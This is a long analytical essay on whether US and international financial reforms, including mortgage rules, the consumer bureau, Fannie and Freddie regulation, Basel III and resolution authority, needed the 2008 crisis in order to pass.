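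The obstacle here was mostly what Fed officials believed about regulation. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, recalled that "the mind-set was there should be no regulation" unless officials had already identified a problem. Olson's logic about organised interests doesn't explain this very well, since the Fed's governors serve long terms and do not need campaign money. The industry may have won the argument before it reached the Fed, but it is at least as likely that Greenspan believed what he had been saying for decades.

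The Fed changed course before Lehman failed, proposing new mortgage rules in December 2007 and adopting them in July 2008. Leonard (2008) discussed the proposal before a California Senate committee in March 2008, in *Impact of and Reactions to Proposed Regulation Z Revisions*. The rules required lenders to check that borrowers could afford higher-priced mortgages, a category meant to cover nearly all subprime loans. Mortgage losses probably prompted the change, rather than Ben Bernanke's replacing Greenspan as chairman in February 2006. Bernanke had been in office for almost two years before the Fed proposed the rules, and dozens of subprime lenders had failed during that time.

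### What the states did, and how Washington overrode them

States passed many mortgage laws in calm times. North Carolina passed the first in 1999, after federal law had proved too narrow to stop many harmful loans. The Center for Responsible Lending, the advocacy group that led the campaign, says that associations of large banks, community banks, mortgage brokers and estate agents all supported the bill, along with civil rights and consumer groups. The group's paper *The Best Value in the Subprime Market* (2006) puts the number of states that had acted by then, through new laws or regulations, at twenty-eight.

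State laws against abusive mortgage lending are some of the best evidence that tighter financial rules do not need a crisis to pass. The harm was local and visible, since people were losing their houses, and respectable lenders had reasons to want the worst lenders out of business. But most of these laws were narrow, and they could be hard to keep in force. Georgia's 2002 law, one of the strictest, made buyers of some loans liable for the original lender's abuses. Credit-rating agencies then refused to rate securities containing such loans, and within a year the legislature weakened the law.

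Federal regulators also weakened the state laws. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted them and their subsidiaries from most state rules on mortgage lending, a step called pre-emption. The regulator of savings and loans had already done much the same. *Still Mortgaging the American Dream* describes how the agencies did this over the protests of consumer advocates, and how Congress considered overriding state law for every lender. Congress never did, partly because some members instead wanted a federal law as strict as North Carolina's.

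Federal pre-emption of state lending laws did less damage than its critics sometimes imply, because many of the worst lenders were independent companies that still had to obey those laws. Regulators cited this to excuse their own inaction. Calhoun (2008) replied that the Fed had authority over the entire market and stayed "largely passive" even when the warning signs were clear.

### The House mortgage bill of 2007

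In October 2007 Brad Miller, Mel Watt and Barney Frank, three House Democrats, introduced H.R. 3915. It would have required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, banned refinancing that brought the borrower no real benefit, and made the firms that packaged mortgages into securities partly liable for bad loans. Many of the ideas came from state laws and earlier bills that had failed while Republicans controlled the House. In a book he published that year, Gramlich had also called for lenders to judge borrowers by the highest rate they might have to pay instead of the low introductory rate.

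The House passed the bill on 15 November by 291 votes to 127, with 64 Republicans in favour. Christopher Dodd introduced a tougher version in the Senate the next month, but it never left the committee he chaired. Lenders and many Republicans argued that new liability would make credit scarcer just as the market was shrinking. That argument is usually strongest in a downturn, when reformers also have the best evidence. During 2008 the Senate turned to helping borrowers already in trouble.

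One part of the bill, a requirement to license or register people who arrange mortgages, became law in July 2008. The House passed a revised version of the rest in May 2009, by 300 votes to 114, and Congress included much of it in Dodd-Frank. Support in the House hardly changed between the autumn of 2007 and the spring of 2009, even though the worst of the crash came in between. The crash made more difference in the Senate, where the mortgage rules could now be included in a large bill that the leadership was determined to pass.

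### Elizabeth Warren's proposal

In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren published an article, "Unsafe at Any Rate", in the journal *Democracy*. She pointed out that Americans couldn't buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission checked toasters, but could easily get a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of costing them their home. Several agencies shared responsibility for consumer credit, and each put some other job first. Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission to set rules for mortgages, credit cards and other loans, whoever sold them.

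By September 2008 the idea had made too little progress in Congress for anyone to have stopped it. Its prospects were poor, though. It would have taken powers from the Fed and the other bank regulators, who would have resisted, and nearly all lenders would have opposed it. George W. Bush's White House had also spent years defending pre-emption.

In November 2008, after the crash, Senate leaders appointed Warren to the panel overseeing TARP. She became its chair and appeared often on television. Senator Richard Durbin and other Democrats introduced a bill for the commission in March 2009, and Obama put a consumer agency in the White House plan that June. The idea might otherwise have stayed in a small journal for decades, but it became law in three years. Obama might have taken it up without a crash, but he probably would not have found 60 votes for it in the Senate.

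### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and either keep them or turn them into securities that they guarantee. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders owned them. The companies could borrow almost as cheaply as the Treasury because investors assumed the government would rescue them. The rules also required them to hold much less capital than banks.

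In 1992 Congress gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a regulator that lacked bank supervisors' powers over capital, enforcement and the closing of failed firms. Armando Falcon, who later ran the regulator, called it "structurally weak and almost designed to fail" in testimony quoted in *Securitization and Derivatives*, from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash. The companies used their political strength to keep the regulator weak. From 1999 to 2008 they spent $164 million on lobbying, and their employees and political committees gave another $15 million to federal campaigns, according to Brooksley Born, a member of the commission.

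Accounting scandals gave reformers an opportunity. Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had misstated its profits by billions of dollars, Fannie Mae had to make a similar admission the following year, and both lost their chief executives. On 26 October 2005 the House passed a bill to create a stronger regulator, by 331 votes to 90. The Senate Banking Committee had already approved a stricter bill, which would have made the companies shrink their own holdings of mortgages. All of the committee's Democrats voted against it, and the full Senate never took it up.

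Lobbying helped kill the Senate bill. Freddie Mac paid a Republican consulting firm $2 million to stir up opposition among the constituents of wavering Republican senators. The White House, meanwhile, opposed the House bill as too weak, and Michael Oxley, the Republican who had steered it through, later blamed the administration for turning down the only compromise available. Many Democrats wanted a fund for affordable housing and feared that a smaller Fannie Mae would mean fewer loans for poorer families. A majority in Congress probably supported some kind of reform, but no version had enough votes.

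Paulson, who became Treasury secretary in 2006, was more willing to compromise. In May 2007, seven weeks after New Century's bankruptcy, the House passed another bill by 313 votes to 104. The Senate banking committee did not approve a similar bill until May 2008, when it voted 19 to 2 in favour, compared with 11 to 9 in 2005. In July, shares in the two companies lost nearly half their value in a week, and Paulson asked for emergency authority to support them. Congress included both the bill and this authority in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which passed the Senate by 72 votes to 13. Bush signed it on 30 July.

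The new regulator could set capital requirements, limit the companies' holdings and take over a company that failed. It took over the companies less than six weeks later. James Lockhart, who led it, told the inquiry that the companies had for years "resisted the very legislation that might have saved them".

Lehman's collapse therefore cannot explain this law, which passed more than six weeks earlier. But the financial system was already in trouble when it passed. House prices had been falling for about two years, Bear Stearns had needed a rescue, and the companies themselves were close to failure. Congress added little after September 2008. In Dodd-Frank, it left the future of both companies undecided and asked the Treasury for a study.

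### Were some of the bills about to pass?

One could argue that a bill that had already won 331 votes in the House needed only a little more time, and that the crisis happened first. This argument is quite persuasive for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because both parties accepted that the companies' regulator was too weak and had narrowed their differences by 2007. Even if house prices had fallen no more than usual, Congress would probably have passed a somewhat weaker version of the July 2008 law by about 2010.

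A large majority in one chamber does not necessarily mean that a bill was close to becoming law, because members can safely support a bill they expect the other chamber to block. In the 1980s the Senate voted by wide margins to loosen Glass-Steagall, but the bills failed in the House. The House passed H.R. 3915 only weeks after it was introduced, and the bill still faced a closely divided Senate and a Republican president. It also owed its majority to the subprime losses, since similar bills had failed to advance in 2005. Derivatives regulation never came close to passing. Support for it peaked in 1994 and had mostly disappeared by 2000.

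The objection works best against the claim that no similar reform could have passed without a crisis. It is less effective against the claim that reforms this strong needed one, because the bills that came closest to passing were mostly weaker than what became law.

### Would the proposals have prevented the crisis?

Another objection is that these proposals were less valuable than they look in hindsight. Mahoney argues in *Deregulation and the Subprime Crisis* that the 2000 act mostly confirmed existing practice, and that even a power to ban over-the-counter derivatives would probably not have prevented the crisis or made it much milder. Banks and investment firms had been legally free for decades to do most of what later ruined them. Three Republican members of the official inquiry, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented from its account and found that derivatives other than those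 tied to credit had not contributed meaningfully to the crisis.

The majority on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "was avoidable". The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for mortgages than for derivatives. Sheila Bair of the FDIC testified that simple rules in 2000 or 2001 could have done a lot to stop the bad lending. Lenders would have had to document borrowers' incomes and check that they could still pay after the interest rate reset. Bernanke called the failure to regulate mortgages the Fed's most severe failure of the episode. Such rules would probably have made the crisis considerably smaller, because the worst loans of 2005 and 2006 could hardly have met them.

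In 1994, GAO wanted a federal regulator for the derivatives affiliates of insurance companies, and AIG's swaps came from such an affiliate. AIG later acquired a federal supervisor of sorts because it owned a savings and loan, but that supervisor failed to see the danger in time. A law like the one GAO wanted would have helped only if the regulator had also required capital or collateral against the swaps.

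Dodd-Frank might have needed a crisis to pass even if none of the earlier proposals would have worked. But doubts about whether they would have worked affect how to interpret their failure to pass. If experts honestly disagreed about the danger in 1998, legislators could have rejected Born's ideas without being beholden to the industry. In that case, the crash changed votes partly by settling a factual dispute, and not only by making people angry. Larry Summers, who opposed the concept release as deputy Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the framework for derivatives was "manifestly inadequate" by 2008. Better evidence might have persuaded some opponents earlier. But Greenspan remarked in 1998 that the market had never been through a downturn, so it's not clear what evidence short of a downturn would have been enough.

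### Which proposals needed the crisis

The table applies the three meanings of "required" to each group. It lists the consumer bureau separately because the bureau's prospects were so different from those of the mortgage rules. "The crash" means the events of September 2008, and "the housing slump" means the mortgage losses and falling prices of the two years before.

| Proposal | Did any reform at all need a crisis? | Did reform this strong need one? | Did reform by 2010 need one? |
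|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | No for narrow changes, as the 2008 farm bill showed; probably yes for anything covering the large dealers | Almost certainly, and it needed the crash | Almost certainly |
| Mortgage lending rules | No; many states had acted, and the Fed already had the power | Probably; the housing slump was enough for the Fed's 2008 rule and the House bill, but perhaps not for the Senate | Probably, though the housing slump might have been enough |
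| Consumer bureau | Probably, for a separate agency | Very probably, and it needed the crash | Almost certainly |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Probably not; both parties wanted a stronger regulator by 2005 | Probably, but the housing slump was enough | Probably not for a weaker law; the 2008 act needed the slump |

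## How far bank capital and liquidity reform had moved before 2008

Dodd-Frank needed sixty votes in the Senate, whereas unelected central bankers and supervisors wrote Basel III. If a crisis matters mainly because public anger can outweigh lobbying, the Basel Committee should be able to act without one.

Before 2008, bank capital and liquidity reform could advance to some extent without a crisis. The Basel Committee rewrote its capital rules in fairly calm times, and its staff drafted a liquidity standard in the 1980s. But the Committee rarely asked banks to hold much more than they already did.

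### What earlier shocks had produced

Central bank governors decided in September 1974 to create the Basel Committee in response to a bank failure. Herstatt, a fairly small German bank, had collapsed that year after speculating on currencies. Other banks had already paid it German marks and never received the dollars it owed them in New York.

The Basel Committee's first capital standard, Basel I, followed the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, which threatened many large banks with heavy losses. In 1983, while debating a larger US contribution to the International Monetary Fund, Congress demanded a review of capital rules for big American banks (Amrein 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). It also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules so that American banks would not be at a disadvantage. In 1984 Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed minimum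 capital of 5% of total assets to other countries' central bank governors, who rejected it. The United States and Britain announced their own deal in January 1987, and Japan joined later that year. The Committee then quickly reached agreement in December.

So even this agreement among experts was partly due to a legislature and to the risk that three large financial centres would go ahead alone. Basel I also set a cautious capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe loans count for less than risky ones. Most banks already had between 7% and 10%, and earlier suggestions had been for 10% and then 9%.

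These shocks were much smaller than the 2008 crisis, but they were enough to prompt reform. Supervisors began meeting regularly after one modest bank failed, and they agreed on a first capital standard after a debt crisis that most big banks survived.

### Basel II and the banks' own models

Basel II, which the Committee published in June 2004, is the best evidence that experts can rewrite bank rules without a crash. It kept the 8% minimum and added two "pillars", a review of each bank by its supervisor and requirements for public disclosure. Its most important change let large banks use their own estimates of risk to calculate how much capital they needed.

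A bank could need far less capital for its mortgages if it used its own models to set their risk weights. *The Basel III Capital Framework* (Hannoun, 2010) reports that a mortgage counted at 35% of its value under the standard approach, while a bank using its own models could count its best mortgages at 4.15%. The capital required for 100 of risk-weighted assets would therefore cover about 286 of mortgages at the first weight and about 2,400 at the second. No bank held only its best mortgages, but the total assets of the world's 50 largest banks did grow faster than their risk-weighted assets between 2004 and 2009.

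American commercial banks were still using Basel I when the crisis began, so Basel II did less than people sometimes blame it for. The Basel Committee also had a reasonable motive for replacing Basel I, which treated very different loans alike and so encouraged banks to make the riskier ones.

Still, Basel II resembles the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act more than it resembles Basel III. Large banks wanted to use their own models, and the Committee meant to keep the overall amount of capital roughly the same. A committee of experts could pass a very complicated reform in calm times, but Basel II did not require the industry as a whole to give anything up.

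Since the 1980s, American regulators had also required banks to meet a minimum leverage ratio, a cruder safeguard that compares capital with total assets. The ratio ignores risk weights, so a bank cannot improve it by estimating that its assets are safe. But it left out most commitments that banks kept off their balance sheets, and it did not apply to independent investment banks such as Lehman.

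### The liquidity standard that the Committee dropped

A bank can have plenty of capital and still fail because it runs out of cash. George Blunden, the Basel Committee's first chairman, told its opening meeting in February 1975 that its main objective was to help ensure both solvency and liquidity, according to the chapter *Liquidity* (2011) in Charles Goodhart's history of the Committee. Liquidity rules already existed by then. Goodhart points out in *The Financial Stability Watershed of the 1970s* that national banking systems had typically relied on liquidity ratios before they moved to capital ratios.

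*Global liquidity regulation* (Bonner and Hilbers, 2015) uses the Dutch central bank's summaries of the Committee's discussions to explain why an international standard took so long. The Committee set up a liquidity subgroup in 1984, which reported in February 1985. The report recommended a common minimum standard, as for capital, and a later chapter introduced "survival time", or how long a bank could last under stress without help from its central bank. The Committee did not want to pursue this, and its secretariat concluded that liquidity was a matter for national authorities.

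A second subgroup reported in 1987. It doubted that a survival standard was feasible, but the Committee asked it for a simple framework anyway. The result was strikingly close to what Basel III would require:

- It looked one month and three months ahead.
- It compared a bank's stock of easily sold securities with the cash likely to flow out.
- It treated ordinary customers' deposits as more stable than money from financial markets.

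The Committee never discussed the draft in detail because it was occupied with Basel I and trouble at the New York Stock Exchange. The subgroup then turned against common standards altogether. It produced two more papers on managing liquidity risk before the Committee dissolved it in 1992.

Bonner and Hilbers find three main obstacles. One was that many members thought a liquid asset had to be one that a central bank would accept as security for a loan, and central banks had very different lists of such assets. Another was the belief that capital rules would take care of liquidity, since they rewarded banks for holding low-risk assets, which are usually easy to sell. The last was a lack of "supervisory momentum". Without a liquidity crisis behind them, supervisors hesitated even to ask banks for more data.

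The belief about capital was probably wrong, and supervisors could have checked it. Between 1988 and 1993, while German banks were raising their capital to meet Basel I, their cash and central bank reserves fell by 48% relative to a measure of deposits that might be withdrawn. At Spanish banks, the ratio fell by 70%. Across 27 countries, capital and liquidity were negatively correlated from 1988 to 1992, at −0.38, though they were hardly correlated over the whole period from 1980. The measure is crude, because the ratio would also fall if a central bank lowered its reserve requirements. Still, by the mid-1990s anyone with the figures had reason to doubt the belief, but the group that might have looked at them no longer existed.

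In 2000 the Committee published fourteen principles for managing liquidity, with no numerical minimum. Interest revived a few years later. In 2007 the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, said that cross-border business was a reason to harmonise liquidity rules, but it wanted them to be "qualitative", not "prescriptive, quantitative requirements". The Committee also formed a new working group, which found that differing national rules were costly for international banks. The industry had something to gain from some sort of agreement, so one might have come without a crisis, but it would almost certainly have been soft.

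The Committee's response to the first stage of the crisis supports this guess. Funding markets seized up in August 2007, and Bear Stearns nearly failed the following March because it ran short of cash. In June 2008 the Committee issued a longer and better set of liquidity principles, which still set no minimum. It started work on binding ratios only after Lehman failed. Ten months of serious liquidity trouble had produced only guidance, which is fairly strong evidence that binding standards needed the larger shock. Supervisors might eventually have adopted them after a smaller one, but they were moving slowly.

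### Thinking about the system as a whole

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had spent years developing macroprudential ideas, which concern the financial system as a whole. Clement (2010), in *The term “macroprudential”*, traces the word to a meeting of the Basel Committee in June 1979, when officials were worried about how fast banks were lending to developing countries. A draft public statement in 1980 said that supervisors needed to take this wider view. The governors left that out of the final version because some people felt it might suggest that supervisors had been doing their work badly. The officials who reviewed Long-Term Capital Management in 1999 were in much the same awkward position.

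Andrew Crockett, who ran the BIS, gave the clearest early statement of the idea in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000). He argued that behaviour that is sensible for one bank can be harmful when all banks do it. One bank is wise to lend less in a recession, but if every bank does so, the recession gets worse and more borrowers default. He also argued that risk builds up near the top of a boom, when loans look safest because asset prices are high and few borrowers are in trouble. He therefore thought banks should strengthen their defences in good times and use them in bad ones. He added that rules should be stricter for banks whose failure would do more damage, though he called applying this to capital requirements "more complicated and controversial".

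Most of the macroprudential part of Basel III is recognisable in that speech, which was given eight years before Lehman failed. The BIS economist Claudio Borio and others developed the theory further, and defined the aim of macroprudential regulation as limiting system-wide distress and the resulting losses to the economy.

Spain put part of it into practice in 2000, in the middle of a lending boom. Banks make "provisions", money set aside against bad loans, and usually increase them only when borrowers run into trouble. Profits therefore look too good in a boom. The Bank of Spain made banks base part of their provisions on losses over past good and bad years. Suppose a bank's loans lose 1 a year on average. In a good year, when actual losses are only 0.2, the bank still sets aside 1, and the extra 0.8 goes into a reserve. In a bad year with losses of 2.5, it can take 1.5 from the reserve.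 (The real rule was more complicated.)

Spain's last major banking crisis had ended about fifteen years earlier, so this is a clear case of a supervisor tightening a rule in good times, even though it reduced banks' reported profits. Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, notes that several authorities in Asia and Europe had also responded to rapid credit growth by tightening limits on mortgage size, provisions or capital requirements. These were national measures that supervisors could take under existing powers, and they mostly adjusted the rules rather than overhauling them. The Spanish reserves were also too small for the crisis that followed, and Spain needed European loans to rescue its savings banks in 2012.

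Malcolm Knight, Crockett's successor, described the remaining obstacles to a macroprudential approach. Accounting bodies and tax authorities disliked provisions for losses that had not yet happened. A country that tightened its rules alone could disadvantage its own banks against the branches of foreign ones. Supervisors also couldn't reliably tell a dangerous boom from a healthy one, and Knight asked whether apparent imbalances that failed to unwind were harmless or simply growing. Politics was another obstacle, given "how famously unpopular it is to spoil a party". Even unelected supervisors face pressure from finance ministers, banks and a public that is enjoying rising house prices.

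In October 2006, even Knight, a leading advocate of the macroprudential approach, thought that Basel II might make the system less prone to booms and busts than Basel I had. It is not surprising that others saw little urgency in changing the rules.

### What Basel III required

The 2010 agreement changed both how much capital a bank needed and what counted as capital. Common equity, which is mainly money from ordinary shareholders and profits the bank has kept, absorbs losses first. "Tier 1" capital adds other instruments that can absorb losses while the bank is still operating, and total capital adds long-term debt that takes losses if the bank fails. The requirements for a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets are as follows.

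| Requirement | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum common equity | 2 | 4.5 |
| Conservation buffer | None | 2.5 |
| Common equity including the buffer | 2 | 7 |
| Tier 1 capital including the buffer | 4 | 8.5 |
| Total capital including the buffer | 8 | 10.5 |

Suppose the bank loses 2. If it started at the Basel II minimum, its common equity is gone. If it started with 7, it has 5 left, still above the minimum of 4.5. But it has used most of its conservation buffer, so it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) explains that many banks kept paying dividends early in the crisis because stopping would have looked like weakness. Because the limits apply to every bank, they make it easier for a bank to stop.

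The real increase in the common equity requirement was larger than from 2% to 7%, because the old definition let banks count items that were worth little in a crisis. Hannoun estimates that 2% under the old rules was worth only about 1% under the new ones, so the minimum rose about sevenfold. But many banks already held more than the minimum. By Hannoun's figures, many had between 1% and 3% of solid common equity before the crisis, so a bank with 3% had to more than double it.

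The minimum for total capital stayed at 8. Much of Basel III's strictness came from making banks meet the requirement with better capital.

The countercyclical buffer, which is meant for credit booms, can add up to 2.5 to the common equity required of the bank in the example, bringing it to 9.5. National authorities announce an increase twelve months ahead and remove the buffer when the danger passes. For an international bank, the rate is an average across the countries where it lends. G-SIBs hold their extra capital on top of this.

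The leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of all a bank's exposures, including those off its balance sheet. For the bank in the example, this matters only if its exposures exceed about 283, because it already needs 8.5 of Tier 1 capital, which is 3% of 283. So the ratio mainly restrains banks whose assets carry very low risk weights. The bank with 2,400 of top-rated mortgages would need 72 of Tier 1 capital, up from 4.

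The liquidity coverage ratio, the thirty-day standard, divides a bank's easily sold assets by its expected net cash outflows, and the result must be at least 100%. The rules set how much of each kind of funding a bank must assume it would lose. In the 2010 version, this was 5% of its most stable household deposits and all of its short-term borrowing from other banks. A bank with 1,000 in such deposits and 100 in such borrowing would plan for outflows of 50 and 100. It could subtract some of the payments due to it, up to 75% of the outflows.

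The net stable funding ratio requires banks to back long-lasting assets with long-lasting funding, measured over a one-year horizon. In the 2010 version, a bank could count 90% of stable household deposits as reliable funding, but only 50% of money from companies. It needed reliable funding for 65% of the value of ordinary mortgages and 5% of the value of the safest government bonds. A bank that funded mortgages with overnight borrowing, as some lenders had done before 2007, would fail this test badly.

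### What the banks and governments bargained down

Bankers argued that the new rules would make loans scarcer and more expensive, and the Basel Committee responded mainly by giving banks more time to comply. Under the September 2010 agreement, the Committee phased in the common equity minimum from 2013 to 2015 and the conservation buffer from 2016 to 2019, so the full 7% requirement took effect more than eight years after the governors agreed on it.

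The governors were even more lenient on the leverage ratio. They agreed only to test the 3% figure until 2017, "with a view" to making it binding in 2018. Hannoun complained in November 2010 of intense lobbying to let supervisors apply the ratio at their discretion. He was a senior BIS official defending the deal, but the long trial period suggests that the opposition was real.

Governments had their own interests in what counted as capital. Capital they had put into banks during the rescues could count until 2018, even if it did not meet the new definition. Banks that were not ordinary share companies, including many of Germany's public-sector banks, could phase out some of their old capital over ten years. The governors also let banks count limited amounts of certain doubtful items, such as tax credits that have value only if the bank makes a profit.

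An impact study found that the first liquidity proposals would greatly affect banks and markets, and the Committee softened them before publishing the rules in December 2010. It also postponed the two ratios to 2015 and 2018. The critics included some central bankers, such as Christian Noyer, the governor of the Bank of France, who said in 2010 that the ratios could not be applied as they stood, partly because of their effects on lending between banks. In January 2013 the Committee loosened the thirty-day ratio again, cutting the assumed loss of many company deposits from 75% to 40% and letting banks count some shares, lower-rated corporate bonds and mortgage securities as liquid.

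The Committee's research suggested that 7% was on the low side. Hannoun cites its estimate that going from 7% to 8% would reduce the yearly chance of a banking crisis by at least one percentage point, worth 0.2% to 0.6% of GDP a year before subtracting the costs. The Committee settled on 7% even just after the worst crisis in decades, so it probably would not have agreed to that much in 2006.

### Were the ideas ready?

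The precursors give a good deal of support to the argument that the ideas were ready by 2008 and that only the level of capital depended on the crisis.

| Basel III element | Closest precursor | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity minimum | The 2% minimum in Basel II | In force, but low and loosely defined |
| Conservation buffer | US limits on dividends at weakly capitalised banks | National law, with no international version |
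| Countercyclical buffer | Crockett's proposal and Spain's provisioning rule | A clear principle and a related national rule, but no agreed way to set the size |
| Leverage ratio | The US ratio and Volcker's 1984 suggestion | In force in the United States, but rejected by the other governors |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | The 1987 draft | A developed outline without agreed numbers |
| Net stable funding ratio | No comparable draft at the Committee | New after the crisis |

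The idea of macroprudential regulation existed before the autumn of 2008. Four of the six reforms had a well-developed precursor, the conservation buffer had a partial one, and only the net stable funding ratio was largely new.

For liquidity, however, the crisis was needed to get any binding standard, not just a strict one. The Committee had a workable outline in 1987 but still had no binding standard in 2008. The crisis was also needed to get an international leverage ratio, which the governors had rejected even after the Latin American debt crisis.

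It also understates how much the Committee learned from the crash. Its members could work out roughly how much capital would have saved the banks that failed. One of the Committee's groups found that the leverage ratio was the best measure for separating the banks that later needed government support from those that did not. No one could have run that test in 2006. The Committee could learn less about liquidity, because a failed bank's records show when it ran out of cash but not how much more it would have needed. Bonner and Hilbers say this is why the Committee had to set the liquidity ratios more theoretically.

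The largest change was in what people were prepared to believe. Clement found about 5,000 web pages from 2000 to 2007 that used the word "macroprudential", and about 123,000 from January 2008 to early 2010. The web was growing, and the count doesn't show whether writers understood the term, but such a steep rise is hard to explain without the crisis. By then, VoxEU's *We are all macroprudentialists now* described the macroprudential approach as an old idea whose time had come.

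Research on American regulators suggests that this change of mind affected the rules. James's *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* uses speeches, hearings and seventeen interviews to compare how strictly regulators treated banks and asset managers after 2008. Bank regulators who had come to see markets as unstable, and who faced pressure from politicians and campaigners with similar views, went further than Dodd-Frank and Basel III required. Asset managers went through the same crisis but faced fairly light rules until 2015. James concludes that lobbying and the facts of the crisis cannot explain the difference unless regulators' beliefs are also taken into account. The study compares only two industries, so other explanations remain possible. But the finding fits the Basel record well, because the Committee had mostly lacked conviction before 2008, though it also had to worry about competition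 between countries.

Experts therefore seem to need a crisis less often than legislators do, and partly for a different reason. Without a crisis, the Committee would probably have produced better liquidity guidance, some common reporting and further repairs to Basel II by about 2015. A few countries would have copied Spain. A common equity requirement of 7% and binding liquidity ratios would not have come until enough supervisors stopped trusting the banks' own estimates of risk, and before 2007 a long run of good results seemed to support those estimates.

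## Systemic-importance designation and the failed attempt after Bear Stearns

American officials had treated some banks as too big to fail since at least 1984. That year the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, protected every creditor of Continental Illinois, one of the country's ten largest banks. The Comptroller of the Currency also told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. His statement was the closest thing to an official list of systemically important firms before the crisis, but it did not subject those banks to stricter rules. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw later found that share prices rose at the banks named in the press, presumably because investors had learned of a free guarantee.

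### Rules and warnings before 2008

Congress tried to limit such rescues in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis. A new deposit insurance law made the FDIC deal with each failed bank in the way that cost its fund least, which usually meant losses for large depositors and other creditors. Under the law's "systemic-risk exception", the FDIC could protect everyone if the least costly method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. This required the agreement of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Fed's board and the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. They first used the exception in the last days of September 2008. It covered only insured banks, not investment banks or insurers.

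In *Too Big to Fail* (2004), Gary Stern, who ran the Minneapolis Fed, and his colleague Ron Feldman argued that the 1991 law had not solved the problem. A government may promise never to rescue a large bank's creditors, but once the bank is about to collapse, a rescue looks less harmful than letting it fail. Creditors know this, so they don't watch the bank's risks closely enough. Stern and Feldman wanted supervisors to prepare for a large bank's failure so that it would do less harm, for example by rehearsing one. The economist Frederic Mishkin, who joined the Fed's board in 2006, replied in a review that year that they had exaggerated the problem and that the 1991 law was working fairly well.

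Hank Paulson's Treasury began its blueprint for reorganising the regulators in 2007, when the main worry was that American markets were losing business to London. It published the blueprint on 31 March 2008, two weeks after Bear Stearns nearly failed. The plan would eventually have replaced the existing agencies with regulators organised by purpose, including one for the safety of individual firms and one for business conduct. The Fed would have overseen the stability of the whole market. Paulson said at the time that the plan was not a response to the crisis and that its larger ideas would take years. The plan also had no procedure for closing a failing investment bank, which he turned out to need first.

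### The request to Barney Frank

Bear Stearns funded much of its business with very short-term loans secured by its bonds. In a bankruptcy, most creditors must wait for a court, but these lenders could have taken the bonds and sold them at once. Prices would have fallen, hurting other firms that held similar bonds. The FDIC could take over a failing commercial bank and avoid such a rush, but as EconoFact's *The Dodd–Frank Financial Reform* explains, it had no such power over other financial firms. Officials therefore saw only two choices, a rescue or a potentially catastrophic bankruptcy, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *The Financial Crisis and "Too Big to Fail"* (2012). In March 2008 the Fed chose a rescue, using an emergency lending power.

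Paulson and Ben Bernanke wanted a third option. They approached Barney Frank, the House committee chairman, about legal authority to close a failing investment bank in an orderly way, but they did not get it.

Paulson and Bernanke also made the case in public. In June, Paulson urged Congress to start reviewing the Fed's powers over systemic risk quickly (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Treasury Chief Calls on Congress to Promptly Consider New Authorities*, 2008). Both men testified to Frank's committee on 10 July, in a hearing reported by ABC7 New York. Bernanke defended the Bear Stearns rescue but said, "This is not something I want to do again." He suggested that Congress consider new tools for liquidating a "systemically important securities firm" and a more formal process for deciding when to use them. Paulson, who had recently outlined a similar proposal, said that financial firms had to be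 allowed to fail if markets were to discipline them.

Nobody at the hearing seems to have defended the existing arrangement. Spencer Bachus, a senior Republican on the committee, wanted a "shock absorber" to protect taxpayers, though he called it a tall order. Frank thought it more important to "do it right" than to act quickly. Bernanke and Paulson agreed, and Paulson conceded that it would be hard to get anything done that year. Everyone expected to leave the matter to the next president and the next Congress.

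Lehman's shares plunged that same morning. Many analysts already considered it the weakest of the big Wall Street firms, and it had just reported a quarterly loss of about $3 billion. Lehman filed for bankruptcy sixty-seven days after the hearing, and the Fed rescued AIG the next day. On 19 September Frank complained on C-SPAN that it was "kind of odd" for an unelected official to decide who got a loan, according to CU Times' *The Paulson Bernanke 700 Billion Bailout Plea Lays an Egg in Congress* (2008). Bernanke had suggested a formal process in July to deal with much the same problem.

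### How large a shock did it take?

The collapse of Bear Stearns was probably too small a shock to prompt reform. Its creditors lost nothing, JPMorgan Chase took over its business, and markets calmed for a couple of months. A successful rescue gives voters little to be angry about, as the aftermath of Long-Term Capital Management had suggested.

The election calendar is a serious rival explanation. The hearing was less than four months before a general election, and Congress was due to be in recess for part of that time. Paulson served an unpopular, outgoing president, and Democrats had good reason to think they could write a law they preferred in 2009. Yet Congress passed two other major financial laws between July and the election.

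| What Paulson asked for in 2008 | Was a bill ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power to wind down investment banks (June and July) | No | No law before the election |
| Emergency authority to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (13 July) | Yes, a related bill was well advanced | Law on 30 July |
| $700 billion for TARP (September) | No, the Treasury's first draft was three pages long | Law on 3 October, after the House had first voted it down |

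Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac make a particularly good comparison because the dates nearly coincide. On 10 July Paulson told Frank's committee that the two companies' regulator considered them adequately capitalised, and three days later he asked for emergency powers to support them. He could add that request to a bill that legislators had been arguing over for years. No such bill existed for investment banks, and this probably mattered more than the timing.

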